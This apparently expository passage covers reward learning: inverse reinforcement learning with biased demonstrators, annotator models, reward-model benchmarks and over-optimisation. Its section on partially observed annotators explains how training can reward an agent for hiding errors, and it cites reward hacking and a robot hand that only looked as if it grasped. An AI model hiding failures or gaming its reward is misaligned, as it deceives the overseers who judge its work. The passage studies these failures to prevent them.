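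Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in random 14 × 14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained by using the inferred reward. All four methods used the same kind of network:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting near optimal |
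|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Hyperbolic, unaware of it, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Unbiased, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

Without the near-optimal start, the second version averaged 2.6 per cent, as one would expect if nothing prevents it from learning the reversed pair.

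Learning the demonstrator's bias helped on average, but assuming optimality did about as well for every demonstrator without noise, even the biased ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often still reaches the best square eventually, and in these grids the observer only needs to know which square that is. Ignoring systematic bias therefore did little harm in this test, and most of the advantage of learning came from handling noise.

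The network also planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 per cent. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, for whom the exact planner scored between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent, but over all twelve demonstrators the exact planner averaged 71.9 per cent, below both learned versions. The first learned version also needed 7,000 tasks with known rewards, which would be very hard to collect from a real person.

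A person's bias can help the observer infer their reward function, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks the fall and heads for the larger prize, so the observer learns which prize is larger.

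An observer can also try to expose a bias by intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who learns by trial and error which option is best. Suppose one café's coffee is good 80 per cent of the time and another's 40 per cent, but the user notices only half of the good cups. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose cafés are good 40 and 20 per cent of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two users apart better than by guessing.

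Confirmation bias is easier to detect. If the observer arranges a long run of bad cups at a café the user already trusts, an unbiased user leaves, while a biased one explains the bad cups away and stays. The test doesn't work on the user who misses good cups, because she perceives the bad ones correctly. It also requires giving people bad outcomes on purpose, and the proof assumes the observer already knows what form the bias would take.

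### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a practitioner needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data:

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
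|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions have the most | Only the amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the amount of noise |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most misspecification. Suppose it predicts from the driver's true reward that she will take the better route 73 per cent of the time, but she takes it only 60 per cent of the time. A learner using the model will misjudge the strength of her preference but still find the right route. This works only if the person's most likely action is the best one, which is not true of the coffee drinker. None of the models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transitions.

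That result treats any difference, however small, as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the same researchers measured the size of the error, using a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike. They found that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transitions can produce a distance of 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

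A larger version of the coffee example shows how this can happen. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1,000 now and −1,005 tomorrow. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at about 1,000 − 995 = 5 and takes it. A learner that assumes a factor of 1 infers that the total reward is positive, though it is −5. A one per cent error in the discount factor reversed the sign because two large rewards almost cancelled. Potential shaping can add cancelling pairs to any reward function, so the worst case always exists, but few everyday choices involve large rewards that nearly cancel.

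Skalse and Abate also show that none of the usual noisy models is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. A driver who takes route A 50.1 per cent of the time and one who takes it 49.9 per cent behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. The distance ignores the scale of rewards, so confusing these two drivers counts as a complete failure. The mistake does little harm if both drivers are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and choose very noisily.

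Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too have a negative result. When actions are continuous, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. But the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that happened to be recorded, which is unlikely in practice.

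Their positive result needs two conditions. One reward must fit the true behaviour best, with no ties. The logarithm of each action's probability must also curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward's parameters θ change. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

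The KL divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. In the three-route example, the curvature near the fitted cost per mile was 0.40. If the curvature were at least 0.40 for every plausible cost, a KL divergence of 0.02 would limit the squared error to 0.1, and so the error to about 0.3 points per mile. Halving the KL divergence would halve the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but the bound is loose. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 300, which is too large to be useful.

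In experiments with small grids and a moon-landing game, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted in their planning, overestimated their control or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the assumed model of the person. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this behaviour into the assumed model, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

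Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a single best-fitting reward, that the distance between two rewards' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies, and that nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations and give a simple navigation problem that violates the curvature condition. Their experiments avoid most of the difficulty because they have only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, provided the true one stays among them. A practitioner learning someone's preferences should therefore use few parameters where possible, and refit the reward under several plausible discount factors to see whether the conclusions change.

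A reward learned from a mistaken expert can still transfer to new environments. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does. A driver who always underestimates tolls by a tenth meets this condition, but one who misjudges only unfamiliar roads may not.

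Demonstrators can also neglect something they care about because it is hard to show. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they deliberately control it. Wide variation may also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot asks for more demonstrations aimed at the doubtful features. This recovered the reward better than asking at random.

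### Demonstrating in order to teach

A driving instructor may drive up to a closed bridge just to show a pupil the barrier. An observer who assumes she is taking her best route home would infer that she likes the detour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where a person and a robot both work towards the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

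In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 ≈ 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot infers that she values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, so she gains about 4 points overall by giving up 0.02 at the start. One of each is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

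The robot has to know that the person is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan asked whether a robot that doesn't know this is safer taking behaviour literally or assuming that the person is teaching. They proved that, in games of this kind, the literal assumption is more robust to being wrong. Designers should therefore assume teaching only when they have told people to teach, or have other good evidence that people are teaching.

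### Annotators who judge by regret

Inferring a reward from comparisons also depends on a model of the person. The Bradley–Terry model usually assumes that people compare the summed rewards of two clips. Suppose each clip shows five minutes of driving and the driver loses a point per minute. In both clips she starts 20 minutes from home, but in one she drives towards it and in the other away from it. Both clips total −5, so the model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the clip in which she drives towards home.

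Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people judge by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point:

regret = V*(start) − [ summed reward + V*(end) ]

V* is the best return available from a state. Driving towards home has a regret of −20 − (−5 − 15) = 0, while driving away has a regret of −20 − (−5 − 25) = 10. In a delivery game played by online workers, regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did.

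If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the network learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. This is a good guide while the roads stay the same, but it is misleading after a road closes because it depends on V* for the original roads. Fitting the reward with the regret model avoids this problem, but it requires estimating V* for each candidate reward, which brings back the planning that learning from comparisons had avoided.

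Another remedy is to change the annotators' behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025) reports that training people in a preference model, or rewording the question, moved their answers towards that model.

The distinction matters less for complete answers from a language model. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same point, and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. It can matter when annotators judge part of an answer or one turn of a longer conversation.

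### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Suppose an agent installs software and the annotator sees only its log. Success is worth 1 and failure −1. The annotator believes that a log without errors means success nine times in ten, so she values it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. She therefore gives a failed installation −1 if the agent shows the error and 0.8 if the agent hides it, so training on her judgements rewards hiding errors.

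Leon Lang and colleagues analysed such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They also describe the opposite problem, in which an agent works to look good to the annotator at the expense of the task.

Their remedy is to tell the learner what the annotator saw and believed. If s is the value of a success and h the value of a hidden failure, her judgement then implies only that 0.9s + 0.1h = 0.8. The true values, s = 1 and h = −1, satisfy this equation, but so do s = h = 0.8. If the designer also specifies that a failure is equally bad whether or not it is visible, h must be −1, so s must be 1. Lang and colleagues prove that knowing the annotator's beliefs is sometimes, but not always, enough to determine the reward. In 2025, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed using language models to represent what an evaluator believes, but this work is mostly theoretical. For now, it is more reliable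 to show annotators more, such as the full record of commands and the state of the machine afterwards.

### Annotators who disagree

A reward model fitted to pooled answers treats disagreement as noise. If 73 per cent of choices favour answer A over answer B, it scores A one point higher than B. It does so whether every annotator slightly prefers A, or 73 per cent are certain that A is better and the rest are certain that B is.

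Pooling annotators' comparisons can reverse their average preference. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators value A 2 points more than B, and 40 per cent value B 10 points more than A. The first group chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53 per cent of the comparisons and the reward model scores A about 0.1 points higher than B. But on average, the annotators value B 2.8 points more than A.

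*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that pooled preference learning in effect ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. It proposes learning a distribution of scores for each answer, as the variance-aware reward model of 2026 also does. The designer can then see from a wide spread that annotators disagree, but not whose view should count. If the designer records who made each comparison, the learner can fit a separate reward for each group of annotators, though someone still has to choose how to weigh the groups.

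Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, as with the three people whose rankings no set of scores could reproduce. *Beyond Bradley–Terry Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) handles cycles by giving each answer a vector instead of a number. In the simplest case, the vectors lie in a plane, and the log-odds that one answer beats another depend on the sine of the angle between them. If three answers are spaced 120 degrees apart and the log-odds are 0.8 times the sine, each answer beats the next two thirds of the time, as in the cycle. The model scores an answer only against another answer, so training also requires a method that can use pairwise scores, such as Nash learning from human feedback.

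## Testing a learned reward and limiting the harm of optimising it

Even if annotators behave exactly as the learner assumes, a reward fitted to a limited number of comparisons will score some answers wrongly. Training a policy on that reward favours the answers it scores too highly. If training goes on long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while the outcome people wanted gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. A reward model can pass most of the usual tests and still cause this.

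### Why a small average error can be harmful

Suppose a language model answers a prompt in one of three ways. An ordinary answer is worth 0, an excellent one 3 and a flawed one −5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed answer 6. The reference policy writes the flawed answer once in 10,000 attempts. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's reference probability by exp(learned reward/β), which gives:

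| | Ordinary | Excellent | Flawed | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.9499 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| β = 1 | 0.476 | 0.504 | 0.020 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.239 | 0.686 | 0.075 | 2.51 | 1.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.539 | 0.435 | 4.23 | −0.56 |

At first, weakening the penalty raises both rewards. By β = 0.5, the learned reward is at its highest so far, but the policy is worse than the initial one.

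The reward model seems almost perfect on the reference policy's answers. Its average error is 0.0001 × 11 = 0.0011 points, and it correctly ranks 99.8 per cent of the pairs whose answers differ in quality. But its average error is 4.8 points on the answers of the policy with β = 0.5. Even if the flawed answer were another 10,000 times rarer, it would still overtake the excellent answer, at β = 0.19 instead of 0.48, because the weights grow exponentially as β falls.

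These figures describe the end point of training, which a short run may not reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training of a fixed length. But the paper's upper bound on the probability of such answers shrinks exponentially with training time.

### Held-out comparisons and benchmarks

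The first and easiest test is to set aside some comparisons before fitting the reward model, then count how often the model scores the answer people preferred above the other. A poor result is a good reason to stop and collect more data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not.

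A good result is harder to interpret, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same policy as the training pairs and so rarely contain the answers that training will later favour. In the example, a test of 1,000 pairs has only an 18 per cent chance of including a flawed answer. Disagreement between annotators also limits the score, and a serious error can be hard to tell apart from it.

Benchmarks test reward models on prompts and answers from elsewhere. The answer pairs in the original RewardBench cover chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the model must pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best reached 84.1 per cent. One part uses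 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer. If it strongly preferred "red", training could produce a policy that always answers "red".

Other benchmarks target particular weaknesses. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Long-form RewardBench tests sensitivity to an answer's length and to the position of an error within it, and RewardMATH is used to study over-optimisation in mathematics. But any fixed benchmark has the same limitation as held-out comparisons, because its answers were chosen before the policy in question was trained.

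### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it will choose from a fixed set of answers. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's score on their benchmark and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The evidence is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse results because they had started from a different language model than the policy had. Malik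 and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to measure the true improvement. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They suggest that this is partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a reward model wrongly scores a good answer below the policy's current average, the policy learns to avoid that answer, which does little harm unless it was the best one. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because when that answer is much more common than the best one, training on the true reward can make the policy concentrate on it and take a very long time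 to move away.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answers all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with the improvement were still below 0.4.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The first model scored 87.9 per cent on RewardBench 2 and the second 88.5 per cent. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy trained with the first kept improving, while the one trained with the second collapsed even though its learned reward rose steadily. *R-Align* also found that the first model gave unsound reasons for 20.1 per cent of its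 correct choices and the second for 36.7 per cent.

In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is comforting and uses bullet points, while the other is cold. A reward model that prefers the first for its bullet points gets full marks on the benchmark, but a policy trained on it may learn to use bullet points instead of being kind. Two reward models are not enough to show that unsound reasoning caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched them.

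These results are consistent with each other if a benchmark mainly measures how well a reward model ranks answers like those a policy already writes. Choosing the best of 16 uses only such answers. In the worked example, a flawed answer would appear in about one batch in 600, but reinforcement learning can make it common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model follows individual users' preferences, is a partial exception. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two older benchmarks of the same kind reached at most 0.14 on either. That is an improvement, but 0.37 is still low.

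A benchmark can help rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones for reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, as in a simulator, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter the numbers without altering the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

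C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the first term, but it also subtracts Φ(s) from R(s, A, S′), which enters with a minus sign, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

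distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. Calculating it takes far less computation than training a policy, and the comparison can include transitions that are impossible now but might become possible later.

The distance depends on the coverage distribution. With a single prompt, shaping can only add a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the true and learned scores. In the worked example, it is 0.08 if the coverage distribution is the reference policy and 0.90 if the three answers are equally common. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most proportional to K times the distance. K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The policy that maximises the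 learned reward always writes the flawed answer, so K is 10,000 under the reference policy and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

*STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC on other grounds. EPIC doesn't limit the share of the available reward that we lose, which is what matters in practice. It can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true reward to compare a learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained with different data or methods, and putting more trust in a large group that agree. This check would not detect a mistake that all the models learned from the same annotators.

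### Training a new policy and asking people to judge it

A more demanding test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and examine what the policy does. A policy trained this way on guided cost learning's cost function for pouring transferred only 34 per cent of the almonds. Fu and colleagues made the test harder by also changing the environment when they evaluated AIRL.

Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can fail the test because the reinforcement learning went wrong. The test can also miss errors in a reward that ranks the best outcome correctly but the others wrongly, because these errors go unnoticed until the best outcome becomes unreachable. Running the same training on a known reward helps to detect the first problem, and blocking the option the policy usually chooses helps to detect the second.

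In the last test, people compare the new policy's answers with the reference policy's without knowing which is which. At β = 1 in the worked example, they would probably approve of the new policy, since half its answers are excellent. But 2 per cent are flawed, and a sample of 100 answers has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of these. The average preference can therefore look very good while a rare and serious failure becomes more common. Reading the highest-scoring answers separately is also worthwhile, because further training would favour them.

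Human judgement also fails if the annotators can't see the flaw. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judges watching the same video would have made the same mistake, so someone had to check whether the hand was holding the ball.

### Rewards that nobody refreshes

In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, to test what happens if feedback stops early. They used simulated answers instead of human ones (700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game), so human error could not explain the results.

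The reward trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed as it learned, and a reward fitted to its early behaviour captured only part of the true reward. A new agent loses most rallies, so its clips provide much more evidence about losing points than about winning them.

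### How over-optimisation grows

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

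They used two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, and the other was reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was approximately

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas the gain rises to a peak and then falls, with the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula was not just a convenient fit.

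Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gain lasted longer and peaked higher. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline after the peak to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that annotators saw, and a reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond it. Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward would not explain the decline on its own, because selecting for a high score would then always raise the true reward somewhat.

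These were GPT-3 models from 2022, so the fitted constants are now mainly of historical interest, but the same curve shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

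Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

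The gain from optimising a learned reward can be bounded in a simplified case where the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. At most, a policy can find the best of those 2M, whose reward is about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, so increasing the KL divergence beyond about ln M has no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

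The measured peaks followed √(ln M) closely, with R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A formula based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. In practice, ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL divergence by about 2.3. This rule doesn't give the starting level, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt generalise to others.

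Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of the 8,192 sampled answers instead of training policies, so an answer that the reference policy almost never writes was unlikely to be in the pool. Their gold model, like Gao's, is not a person, so neither study includes the case where annotators prefer answers that only look good.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it doesn't correct the reward. In the worked example, β = 1 works well because the flawed answer starts out rare. If the reference policy wrote that answer 1 per cent of the time, and ordinary answers correspondingly less often, the same penalty would let the flawed answer's share rise to 67 per cent. The penalty is therefore least useful against flaws that the reference policy already has, such as a tendency to write too much.

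Gao and colleagues found no advantage in the KL penalty over stopping early. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher learned reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and reward model. They also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other.

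The learned reward can't be used to decide when to stop training early, because it is still rising at the point where training should stop. The trainer has to save copies of the policy during training and have people judge them, or score them with a reward model trained on different data. Early stopping and the KL penalty both need few extra resources and are worth using, but they don't provide the further improvement that a better reward would have allowed.

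### Ensembles

An ensemble of reward models can score an answer by the average of its members' scores or by the lowest. Suppose one of three models gives the flawed answer 6 while the other two correctly give it −5. The average is −1.3 and the lowest is −5, so either rule would remove the incentive to write it. Neither rule helps if all three models learned from annotators who were fooled, because all three will then give the answer 6.

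When Christiano and colleagues tested removing their ensemble, they also stopped choosing pairs by disagreement, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging. Aouad and colleagues cite later work on language models, including a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues whose title reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if the members share some errors, because an ensemble is most useful against errors that come from chance details of training.

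### Fresh comparisons

Of these remedies, only collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers corrects the reward. At β = 1, the policy in the example writes the flawed answer 200 times as often as the reference policy. A thousand new pairs would contain about 40 flawed answers, while a thousand pairs from the reference policy would probably contain none. If annotators recognise the flaw, the retrained reward model will score flawed answers lower, and training can safely continue.

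Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold reward is b·d·ln k higher than if it covers the same distance in one round. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, the formula also implies that four rounds could reach a peak four times as high as one round, so it must fail at some point, as they acknowledge. Christiano and colleagues' result in Pong is more direct evidence that refreshing helps.

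Guided cost learning collects new robot motions for a similar reason, because each batch can reveal costs that the network has set too low. Nobody has to judge these motions, since the method always treats the demonstration as better, even when it isn't. In RLHF, annotators can recognise improvements as well as mistakes, but someone has to pay them for each new round, and they will approve a flawed answer again if they still can't see the flaw.

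A team that can collect only a fixed number of human comparisons should therefore save some of them until after policy training starts. It can fit a first reward model to the early comparisons, train the policy a short way under a KL penalty, and collect the remaining comparisons on the new policy's answers. Some of these later comparisons should include the answers that the reward model scores highest.
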